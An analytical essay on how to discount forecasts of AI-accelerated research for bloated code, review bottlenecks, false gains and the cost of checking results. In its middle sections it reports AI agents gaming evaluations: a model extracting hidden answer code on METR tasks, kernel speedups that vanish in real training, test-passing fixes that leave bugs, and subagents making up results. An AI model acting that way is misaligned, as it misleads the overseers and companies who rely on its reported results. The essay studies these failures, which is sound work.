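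So the company saved some time by having people check less. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which suggests that quality didn't suddenly collapse. But that figure wouldn't capture problems that develop slowly, such as code that is hard to maintain. Anthropic, too, says that human review has become a bottleneck and that an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. If companies respond by reviewing less, measured output will keep rising, but errors may take longer to find.

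### From code to finished software

The gains get smaller closer to the finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. Developers who used everything from autocomplete to autonomous agents produced:

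| Output | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps overall but no increase in how much people used them.

This is a reason to doubt any estimate based on lines of code. Under Kwa's simplest formula, 17.3 times as many lines would imply an uplift of 4.2, far above the increase in releases. But counting releases can understate progress, because one release can contain more improvements than before, and researchers can learn from an experiment without releasing anything.

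Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of each stage and the human effort the next stage requires. This is well below 0.5, the lowest value Kwa considers plausible, though Kwa's figure is for substitution between code and other research work rather than between successive stages of software production.

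If the elasticity in Kwa's model were also 0.25, researcher uplift could never exceed about 2.5, however fast coding became. Getting eight times as much useful code would require a coding uplift of roughly 270, with researchers spending only about 1.5% of their time on code, which is hard to believe. A coding uplift of 10 would raise useful code output only threefold and researcher uplift to 2.0, which corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.5. On this reading, most of Anthropic's extra lines would be wordy or of little use, and the multiplier would be close to Kwa's range after the correction for wordiness.

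The bottlenecks may not last. Demirer, interviewed by Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity*, blames some of them on mechanical tasks that AI isn't yet good at. If AI learns to do those, more of the code that developers already write could become finished software.

### Passing the tests without fixing the problem

Apart from wordy code and slow review, an AI may also exploit its score. This risk is greater when an automatic test decides whether the AI has succeeded. SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, gives an AI a real bug report and checks its fix with the project's tests. METR (2026) had four people who maintain three of these projects review 296 AI-written pull requests as if deciding whether to accept them.

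The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. The Decoder reports that many of these failed to fix the underlying problem, while others broke different parts of the code or were poorly written. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for developers, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. The summary adds that the reduction was still about half after METR adjusted for how often maintainers reject human-written code.

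A fix that passes the tests but leaves the bug in place is a false gain, whether or not the AI was trying to exploit the tests. Poor style is a smaller loss because someone can clean it up. In normal work, a maintainer would also send a bad fix back with comments, and the AI could try again. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85% as AI came to write about 90% of them.

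METR also found some evidence that acceptance by maintainers is improving more slowly than test scores, so the gap between them may be growing. That would make forecasts based on benchmarks too fast, but the evidence that the gap is growing is weaker than the evidence that it exists.

### When Claude grades Claude

Anthropic also uses its own models to rate how much they contribute to research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This measure, the R&D Automation Index, usefully covers research as well as code. But Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, and they may share blind spots with the models they rate. If newer models also give higher ratings for the same work, that could explain part of the increase.

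A share of the work is also different from a speedup. If people spent no time on that 26% and AI didn't help with the rest, research output would be 1/0.74 = 1.35 times what people could produce alone. The real figure could be higher because AI does help with the rest, or lower because supervising Claude takes time.

Other Anthropic results have the same weakness. By Claude's own judgment, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone on an unproductive detour and asked Claude for the next step. A separate Claude that could see how the session ended preferred Claude's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, and the judge preferred Claude's suggestion only about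 20% of the time. This check makes it less likely that the judge simply favors Claude, but it also shows how much the result depends on which moments Anthropic picks.

### Which losses are left to subtract

Anyone who discounts one of these figures has to know which losses it already includes.

| Starting figure | Losses it already includes | Losses it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code (8 times) | Code that reviewers rejected | Wordy or useless code, other research work, limited compute, false results |
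| Self-reported value (1.4–2 times) | Time spent checking, unimportant tasks | Overconfidence, limited compute, false results nobody noticed |
| Software releases (1.3 times) | Delays and failures before release | Software that nobody uses |
| Pace of finished models (1.7 times) | Checking, limited compute, failed experiments | Benchmark gains that don't help with other work |

Maintainers reject half of the fixes that pass tests, but that is not a reason to halve Anthropic's code count, which covers merged code that has already been through review. Halving the 4.4-fold increase that remains after the correction for wordiness would lower the multiplier in Kwa's simple model from 1.5 to 1.24, largely to account for failures that review had already removed. If automated review lets more bad code through, some further deduction would be justified, but only for the extra errors.

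A forecaster who starts from 1.77 has already allowed for the time researchers spend on other work and for limited compute. Wordy or barely useful code justifies a further reduction, although people can write such code without gaming a metric. Anthropic says it doesn't reward employees for how many lines they write.

None of these counts can reveal a false research result. If an AI agent writes short, correct code for an experiment and then reports a false gain, Kwa's calculation still counts the code at full value.

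## How often automated research reports false gains, and how often human research does

To detect a false research result, someone has to rerun the experiment, try the improvement in a new setting or ask an expert to judge the conclusion. Several groups checked AI agents' results in these ways in 2026, and their findings range from no significant reward hacking to false speedups in more than half of the tests. Human researchers also report improvements that don't hold up, and forecasts based on past progress already include those failures, so the rates for AI agents can't be used directly as a discount.

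### One model, three time horizons

Cheating is now common enough to disrupt a measurement many forecasts rely on. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

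The model's time horizon at 50% success depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It usually counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours. The highest figure is about 24 times as long, or more than four doublings, and is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

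Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solving three honestly, cheating on four and failing three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If METR ignores the four tasks the model cheated on, the rate is three out of six, or 50%. At the 50% threshold, the same ten tasks could therefore be too long for the model, well within its reach or right at its limit. Ignoring tasks also makes the estimate less certain, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

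The best figure depends on the question. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so 11.3 hours may understate what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. But a company that needs the work done gets nothing from an answer obtained by cheating, so it would count that as failure. Even 11.3 hours could be too high for its purposes, since METR can only mark down the cheating it notices.

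METR judged the model's overall ability from other evidence. Benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, and METR doesn't believe it could fully automate AI research. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

METR didn't publish an overall cheating rate, and it warns that the prompt and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) saw a strong effect of this kind in early experiments for *Aligning Autoresearch*, where research agents "rarely hacked" when explicitly told not to. They also released 169 research runs that contain reward hacking, but these can't be used to estimate how common it is, because the group selected 41 runs that contained real hacks and used an AI model to insert hacks into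 the other 128.

### Choosing agents by their scores

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that choosing agents for their high scores produced agents that cheated less. Their paper, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tested a system built by their own company, Weco AI.

The system, AIDE², uses one agent to improve another that works on research tasks, such as training a model to do well on a given metric. The first agent rewrites the second agent's code, but not the AI model it runs on, and keeps a rewrite only if it raises the second agent's grade. The second agent can see one set of scores while it works, but its grade comes from separate data that it never sees. In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven.

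Srikanth and colleagues then tested for reward hacking on writing faster kernels for graphics chips, a type of task that had not been used in the selection. Each agent tried to make kernels that ran fast when timed in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into code for training real models and measured how much of the speedup remained. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it was more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed or lost over half of that speedup in the training code.

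The original agent did this in 55% of 38 test cases, each of which paired a kernel with a type of model. The rate fell to 39% for an agent from the middle of the process and 32% for the final one. It was also 39% for an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years.

Many of these failures may be unintentional, since a kernel can lose its advantage inside a real model even if the agent didn't try to exploit the test. The figures therefore measure false gains as well as reward hacking. They also understate how often an apparent speedup was false, because the 38 cases include any in which the agent found no speedup, and those can't count as hacking. An agent could therefore lower its rate by finding fewer apparent speedups.

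The sample is small too. The percentages correspond to 21, 15 and 12 cases, so the final agent beat the human-designed one by only three. The fall from 21 to 12 is more convincing, but it comes from a single run of the system, and Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites caused it. One possible cause is a reminder in the prompt that the final score would come from hidden data. Another rewrite penalized unusually high scores in case they were lucky, but when the researchers replayed the agent's choices, the penalty hadn't changed any of them.

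The hidden grade is probably the most important part of the design. An agent whose survival depends on a hidden score gains little from a trick that raises only the visible one. This is good evidence that selection doesn't have to make reward hacking worse, at least when a company can keep the deciding score out of the agent's reach. The best agent still produced a false speedup in about a third of the cases.

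The improvements seem to have been real. On four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, the final agent did as well as the human-designed agent or better. But Srikanth and colleagues couldn't show that a better research agent is also better at improving agents, which a self-sustaining loop requires. They put one of the improved agents in charge of the rewriting and compared it with the human-designed agent over three runs each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, and the differences between runs were too large for a firm conclusion.

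### Research without a score

Many research results have no easily measured number like a kernel's speed. Li and colleagues asked an agent to create a benchmark for AI research agents without human help and to revise it ten times. AI judges found at least one validity problem in each of the first three versions. The main test model got a perfect score on all three, so its scores couldn't show that some versions were more flawed than others. This was a single run in which the same AI model built and judged the benchmark, so the result isn't a general error rate.

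Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used better judges in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when the data given to a model have changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the AI model and additional computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

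Both reviewers rejected the agents' work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering themselves and started with hypotheses much like the original authors'. But they tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and gave up on them too soon. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap".

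Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no significant reward hacking. The agents didn't hide experiments or misrepresent data to support a stronger conclusion, and they dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. In one case a new experiment seemed to overturn an agent's negative result, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Subagents, which the main agents used for parts of the work, made up or misreported results five times. The main agents, which had instructions to double-check this work, caught all five errors. Before the experiment, seven of eleven collaborators on the project had expected the agents to cherry-pick results or keep analyzing the data until something looked significant.

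The agents' main fault was throwing away ideas that might have worked, which is closer to the reverse of a false gain. This makes AI labor less productive, but it doesn't make progress look faster than it is, unless progress is measured by the number of papers. A forecaster should therefore allow for it when estimating how much research AI can do, and shouldn't subtract it again as false progress.

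Two papers are also too few to establish a rate. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. However, they published the reviews and most of the evidence for others to inspect.

They also repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, with a similar outcome. The agent recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding instead of inventing a positive one. The same model cheated often in METR's tests. A likely reason is that METR's tasks had hidden tests and answers to find, while an open research question has no existing answer to copy. If so, the cheating rate on software tasks does not reliably predict how often an AI would falsify research, and good conduct on open questions does not guarantee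 honest work on automatically scored tasks.

### Real gains on narrow tasks

Anthropic reports a much larger gain on a test that it repeats with each new model. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the code run as fast as possible, provided the code passes the same checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

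There is no reason to think the 52-fold speedup is false, but Anthropic warns that it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and cautions against reading it as a speedup of real training. The comparison between models is more informative because it shows that Claude got far better at this kind of work in a year. A forecaster would be mistaken only in using the 52 as an estimate of coding uplift or of the research progress multiplier.

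AI has much less room for improvement on the NanoGPT speedrun, which people had already optimized heavily. METR's results there for the two newest models it tested show how an apparent gain can shrink in stages:

| Reduction in training time | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the agent's apparent gains | about 2% | about 1.6% |
| After METR reran the final code | about 1.5% | about 1% |
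| Part that the contest's maintainer would accept | about 0.9% | about 0.5% |

The first row is a rough total, because it adds up METR's estimates for individual changes that may overlap. On these figures, a little under half of Claude's apparent gain and about 30% of GPT-5.5's remained after the rerun and the maintainer's review, which removed roughly equal amounts.

Not all the losses at review were false gains. The maintainer rejected some changes based on reasonable ideas because they were fitted too closely to the contest's exact target. He also thought much of what he would accept was "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would be less useful for other models. METR had told the agents to confirm promising changes with eight runs each, so they were not reporting their first lucky result.

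Agents have done better elsewhere in the contest. METR (2026) counted four recent speedrun records credited to AI agents as of April 2026. In May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported results from a track scored by training steps instead of time. Contestants on this track are mainly limited to changing the optimizer, the method that adjusts a model during training. The company let two agents make about 10,000 runs over two weeks. The better agent needed 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry.

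That is a 2% reduction, and a search of that size needs careful reruns to tell such a small gain from luck. Even if the gain is real, it may not matter much for larger models. After a later experiment with 18 AI models, Prime Intellect said it lacked "strong conviction" that methods from such a contest would scale up or that anyone would use them to train real models.

The best evidence that an agent's discoveries can work beyond the benchmarks it was trying to improve comes from safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents propose training methods and data to reduce each of ten kinds of bad behavior in AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), without doing much damage to the model's general abilities. The strongest methods worked on the benchmarks the agents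 were trying to improve. They also worked on a benchmark held back from the agents, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents ideas from human researchers at the start didn't improve the results.

These tests are hard to pass by luck. But Chen and colleagues report the successes of the strongest methods, which isn't enough to tell how many of the agents' other ideas would have failed. The tests also cover a modest range of model sizes, whereas companies may test ideas on models hundreds of times smaller than the ones they eventually train.

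In an earlier Anthropic project, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak AI model supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and the level the strong model would reach if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of this gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of compute and 800 hours of work in total. But Anthropic says the result "didn't transfer cleanly" to models of the size it uses in its products. It doesn't say how much of the gain remained, or whether the human researchers' method would have transferred better.

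### People's improvements shrink too

Long before agents could do research, human AI researchers were reporting gains that didn't hold up. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and colleagues at Google tested dozens of proposed changes to the transformer in a single codebase. Most made no meaningful difference, and most of those that helped were either minor or had been developed in that same codebase. The group suspected that many of the reported gains depended on implementation details. They didn't tune the training settings for each change, so some changes might have done better with tuning.

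Improvements can also shrink as models grow. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Kaiyue Wen and colleagues examined new optimizers that earlier papers had claimed made training 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. Part of the advantage came from comparisons with badly tuned AdamW. When they tuned every optimizer carefully, the best ones were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion.

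One of those optimizers was Muon, from the NanoGPT speedrun. METR notes that many others have since adopted it, so a gain that shrinks can still be worth having. The gains from some human discoveries grow instead, as the transformer's did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

There is also evidence that years of competition over one benchmark needn't produce false progress. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues studied an image recognition benchmark that researchers had competed on for most of a decade. They collected new test images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, which looks at first like a clear case of Goodhart's law.

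But the models that had done best on the old images also did best on the new ones. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. If the gains had come only from fitting models to the old images, they should have shrunk on the new test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. The accuracy scores were too high, but the progress from one model to the next was real, and forecasts depend mainly on that progress.

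These examples don't give a single human failure rate. Narang and colleagues tested published changes in unfamiliar code, while METR reran its agents' changes in their original code. The published changes had already survived some selection, but they then faced a harder test. The two results therefore don't show whether agents are more or less reliable than people.

Acceptance by a conference is also weak evidence that a paper is right. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the organizers had repeated the process. This doesn't mean that half of the accepted papers were wrong.

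### What automation adds

Human failures already lower any rate of progress estimated from past research, including Forethought's r. In one small example, two leading contributors to the speedrun told METR that most of their time went into ideas that failed. METR's estimate of 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed includes at least some of that time.

Suppose 50% of the improvements reported by people hold up, compared with 40% of those reported by agents, and the improvements are otherwise alike. A forecast based on human research already assumes that half of reported improvements will fail. An agent's reported improvement is 80% as likely to hold up as the forecast assumes (0.4/0.5), so the forecaster should deduct 20%. A forecaster who looked only at the agents' failure rate would mistakenly deduct 60%. If 60% of the agents' improvements held up, the forecaster should raise the estimate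 instead.

The full failure rate is the right deduction only when a forecast starts from raw AI results. A forecaster who counts GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success, or adds up the gains that METR's agents measured in their own experiments, has not yet allowed for failure. The pace of finished models already reflects past false gains, so a forecast based on it needs no further deduction for them.

Automation could also increase the losses from false gains without making individual results less reliable. In human research, other researchers slowly tried out new methods and dropped those that disappointed them. If agents produce results faster than anyone can test them, and a company builds on them anyway, the same error rate could do more damage. The amount of extra damage depends on the resources needed to check results.

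None of the groups that tested agents measured how much more often agents fail than people do. The 39% figure that Srikanth and colleagues use for comparison is for an agent that people designed, not for people writing kernels. METR estimated how much work people need to speed up NanoGPT training, but not how often people's apparent gains disappear on a rerun. Kirgis and colleagues did not have a human team attempt the same questions with the same six days and budget.

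The closest comparison is of ideas rather than results. Srikanth and colleagues cite two 2025 papers by Si and colleagues on research proposals from AI and from human experts. Reviewers could rate the AI's ideas as more novel, but that advantage narrowed once researchers carried out the ideas. This suggests that reviewers can overrate AI proposals more than human ones. It doesn't show the same for finished experiments, in which an agent has already tried the idea and seen whether it works.

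A direct test would give people and agents the same research problem and budget, and collect every improvement that either group considered real. Someone who didn't know which group produced each improvement would then rerun it on new data and on a larger model. If the agents' gains shrank more than the people's, a forecast based on past progress would still need to be discounted for false gains by the difference.

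## What it costs to check a result

A company can rerun the experiment behind every improvement that its AI agents report, but each check takes staff time, compute, or both. AI could save most of the staff time. Compute is harder to save, because some improvements can be verified only in a large training run.

### Checking in people's time

Let v be the share of a project's time that people spent on checking before they had AI. Let s_v be how many times faster AI makes the checking, and s_g how many times faster it makes everything else. Then:

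speedup = 1 / (v/s_v + (1 − v)/s_g)

In the earlier ten-day project, checking took a tenth of the time (v = 0.1). Suppose AI does everything else 30 times faster. If checking takes as long as before, the whole project goes 7.7 times faster, and people spend 77% of it checking. If AI also makes checking three times faster, the project goes 15.8 times faster.

Doubling the speed of checking would raise the speedup from 7.7 to 12.5, while doubling the speed of everything else would raise it only to 8.7. A company could also reach 12.5 by skipping half the checks, much as the software firm with the pull-request target let human review decline, but the company would then build on more false gains.

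The formula assumes that each project needs as much checking as before. If agents report three times as many results for each real one, people have three times as much to check, and the speedup falls from 7.7 to 3. Removing false results before a person looks at them therefore helps a great deal.

### What a rerun removes

Suppose agents test 1,000 changes to a training method, and 5% are real improvements. The test detects 80% of the real improvements but also passes 5% of the useless changes. On average, it passes 40 of the 50 real improvements and 47.5 of the 950 useless changes, so more than half of the reported gains are false even though no agent cheated.

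The company now repeats the test on the 87.5 changes that passed, with new random seeds and new data.

| Stage | Total runs | Real gains | False gains | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first test | 1,000 | 40 | 47.5 | 54% |
| After the rerun | 1,087.5 | 32 | 2.4 | 7% |

The second round adds about 9% more runs and removes 95% of the false gains, but it also discards eight real ones. The company can avoid most of that loss by running each change twice in the second round and averaging the results. If the noise follows a bell curve, this raises the round's power to about 97%, so the company keeps about 39 real gains. The two rounds together then take 17.5% more runs than the first test alone.

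The share of surviving gains that are false depends on how good the agents' ideas are. If only 1% of the changes are real, 28% of the gains that survive the rerun are false. Another rerun cuts that to about 2% and needs only nine more runs, because so few changes are left. Catching false gains that come from chance therefore takes little compute, and a company that builds on many of them has probably chosen not to check.

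### Why the winners look too good

The luck that can make a useless change look like an improvement can also make a real improvement look larger than it is. If the 50 real improvements in the example are all equally good, the 40 that pass will look about 14% better on average than they are. The best-looking of the 50 will look about 1.9 times as good as it is.

The bias is worse for small gains. If the test detects improvements of a given size only half the time, the ones that pass look about 1.5 times as large as they are. If it detects them a fifth of the time, they look 2.7 times as large. Agents working on code that people have already optimized heavily will mostly find small gains, so their reported totals need the largest corrections.

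A rerun gives an unbiased estimate if the team records the new result, whatever it is, and ignores the old one. Reporting only the reruns that also went well brings the bias back.

Outsiders can correct for the bias only if they know how many attempts there were. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined the public record of 24 automated research systems and, for a third of them, found no disclosure of how the developers selected the results they reported.

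### What a rerun misses

A rerun won't catch false gains caused by a flaw it shares with the first test. Suppose 10 of the 47.5 false gains arose because test questions had leaked into the training data, and the rerun uses the same questions. All 10 will pass again. The final list will contain 32 real gains and about 12 false ones, making it 27% false instead of 7%. More reruns won't help, because they will keep passing the 10 and occasionally reject a real gain. The company needs a different test, preferably from someone who didn't write the original.

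A real gain on a small model can also disappear on a large one, and new optimizers lost part of their advantage this way. Whitfill and Wu (2025) suggest in a footnote to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that algorithms may lose value as companies scale up, so one that suited GPT-2 might be bad for GPT-4. If so, a company has to recheck its old improvements as well as its new ones.

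Finally, a change can improve a skill the company measures and harm one it doesn't. A training method might raise coding scores while making the model worse at admitting uncertainty, and repeating the coding test would confirm the gain without revealing the harm. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) compares this to a familiar problem in employment, where strong rewards for measured work lead people to neglect work that isn't measured.

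Testing more skills helps, but it produces false alarms. If a company tests 20 unaffected skills and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing harm, a harmless change will fail at least one of them 64% of the time. The company must then rerun those tests too, or accept small losses that it can't distinguish from noise.

### Large tests and scarce compute

The surest way to find out whether a gain holds at scale is to test it at scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If we count those final runs as a single run that uses one unit of compute, nine units remain for experiments.

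If each test in the example needs a thousandth of a unit, testing all 1,000 changes takes one unit and the rerun takes another 0.09. But testing the 34 surviving changes separately at full size would take 34 units, nearly four times the experiment budget. Testing them at a tenth of full size would take 3.4 units, more than a third of the budget. The company could put all 34 into one full-size run, but it wouldn't learn which had helped.

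Faster researchers make this shortage worse. If agents proposed 30 times as many changes, even the small first tests would take 30 units. The agents would then depend on the better-chosen experiments that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. They used 27 annual observations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. With a fixed supply of compute, adding labor can keep raising research effort if the elasticity is above 1, but research effort eventually reaches a ceiling if it is below 1.

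They looked at how much more compute per employee the companies used as wages rose relative to the price of compute. The elasticity was 2.58 when they assumed that researchers simply need compute, which makes labor a good substitute for it. The estimate fell to −0.10 when they assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest models. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

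The same data can give such different answers because compute became much cheaper while models became much larger. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If researchers just need compute, companies were switching to the input that had become cheaper. But the cost of an experiment near the size of the latest models rose faster than wages. If researchers need those experiments, companies kept paying for something that had become more expensive, presumably because labor couldn't replace it.

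Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The level of that ratio doesn't affect the elasticities, but a change in it over time would. They warn that assuming a constant ratio could make the −0.10 badly wrong, because it implies that the number of large experiments a company can run never changed. The 2.58 fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe their results as qualitatively similar across such checks, but 0.89 is below the crucial value of 1, although the margin of error includes 1.

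Forecasts of a takeoff on fixed hardware depend heavily on how easily research labor can substitute for compute. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, Whitfill and Wu's model allows explosive progress only if each improvement makes the next one so much easier to find that human researchers alone could have set it off. They consider that implausible. Some models don't include this question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* deliberately leaves out limits on experimental compute and covers only when AI can replace human thinking.

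AI might loosen the limit by getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a company that can extrapolate accurately from experiments a thousandth of full size gets 1,000 times as many useful experiments from the same computers. They treat this advantage as fixed, but it would grow if agents steadily got better at extrapolating. The company would still need some full-size runs to check its predictions.

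Cunningham and colleagues propose a direct experiment in which a company would give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and compare their progress. To save money, it could vary AI labor instead of human labor. Asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both would be cheaper still. Their guesses would be less reliable than an experiment, but they would concern current research, whereas Whitfill and Wu's data mostly come from before AI agents did research.

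### The case that human checking is scarce

Catalini and colleagues think the main limit will be people. They argue that compute and accumulated knowledge keep making it cheaper for AI to do work, whereas checking the work depends on human time and experience. They express the cost of a check as:

cost of checking = wage × time until the outcome is clear / experience

The time it takes to learn whether work succeeded ranges from milliseconds, for a program that fails to compile, to years, for a venture capital investment. A longer delay makes checking more expensive even if the inspection itself is quick, because someone has to take responsibility for the result in the meantime. Experience helps people predict the outcome sooner, but it also raises their pay. If speed is proportional to experience and pay rises with experience to the power of 1.5, a checker with four times the experience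 works four times as fast but earns eight times as much, so each check costs twice as much.

The number of people who can check results may also shrink. People learn to judge work by doing it, and AI is taking over the junior jobs where they used to learn. Catalini and colleagues conclude that even if AI does 99% of the work, the 1% that people must oversee could hold back growth.

A survey by Ding and colleagues provides some evidence that checking has fallen behind. Of the 24 research systems surveyed, 83% released code, but only 38% released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. Nine systems used their results to decide what to do next, but an outside measurement guided that decision in only one of them, a materials research system that predates language model agents.

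These figures are rough. A second person classified ten of the systems and agreed with the first on only half of the autonomy levels and 60% of the judgments about how results were selected, though the second person had read only abstracts. The survey mostly shows what outsiders can check. An AI company has its own seeds and logs, so the lack of public ones doesn't mean it struggles to verify its own research.

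Catalini and colleagues' theory also fits AI research less well than it fits the wider economy. They expect companies to check too little because other people suffer much of the harm from bad AI work. But a company that trains its next model on a false gain wastes its own compute, so it has a strong reason to pay for checks. Many AI experiments produce results within hours or days, so the delay in the formula is short.

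The argument is also partly true by definition. Once a machine can perform a check, such as running a test on code, Catalini and colleagues count it as ordinary work instead of human verification, so the only verification left is what machines can't do. Their model doesn't estimate how much of AI research only people can check. They also accept that people can sometimes check an answer with little effort without understanding how the AI found it, as with mathematical proofs.

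### How far AI can check AI

Automated checking works best when a test determines whether to accept a result. Ding and colleagues give several examples. Proof assistants accept a mathematical proof only if every step is valid. FunSearch, which made new mathematical discoveries, runs each program its language model proposes and scores the output. AlphaEvolve, a similar system from Google DeepMind, ranks programs by tests written for each task. Whitfill and Wu note that it found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%.

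AI opinions are less reliable. The developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, reported that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell its correct results from flawed ones. Newer models are probably better judges, since Kirgis and colleagues' agents caught their subagents' errors. Even so, adding more AI judges helps much less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about as much as this number of independent judges:

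effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between judges' errors, which made its nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have been expected on fewer than one item.

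A company that treats several AI judges' votes on the same pair of answers as independent will be too confident in its results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested whether ten AI judges preferred one set of answers to another, using repeated samples of 100 pairs. Counting every vote as independent gave a statistically significant result in 79% of samples, while counting each pair once did so in 52%.

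Panels of AI judges can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI-generated product labels, 21 versions of AI judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the full panel did better than any single judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

These correlations give a rough idea of what happens when one AI checks another's research. Suppose the AI researcher and the AI checker each misjudge 20% of changes. If their errors were independent, the checker would catch 80% of the researcher's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.34, it would catch 53%, and with 0.53, only 38%. Errors in research may be more or less correlated than errors in product labels, but the correlation could greatly reduce the share of mistakes the checker catches.

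A checker built on another company's model would therefore be more useful, but an AI company may not want to show its secret research to a competitor's model. It could run an open-weight model on its own computers, though that model might be worse at checking. Rerunning the experiment on new data avoids much of the problem, because the result doesn't depend on the checker's judgment. But if the same AI writes the new test, it may repeat the original mistake.

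People can measure how well the automated checks work without repeating all of them. If they carefully examine 100 randomly chosen results that the AI checkers accepted and find that five are false, the false share of all accepted results is probably between 2% and 11%, whether the agents produced 1,000 results or 100,000. Catalini and colleagues also expect companies to rely on samples, but they warn that people will verify a shrinking share of results.

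Checking only a sample of results is a serious problem when rare errors could ruin a training run or make a model dangerous. Even if all 100 results in the sample were sound, as many as 3% of the rest could be bad. Ordinary false gains are less serious, since each wastes a limited amount of effort and the company can lower its estimate of progress to match the rate of false gains in the sample.

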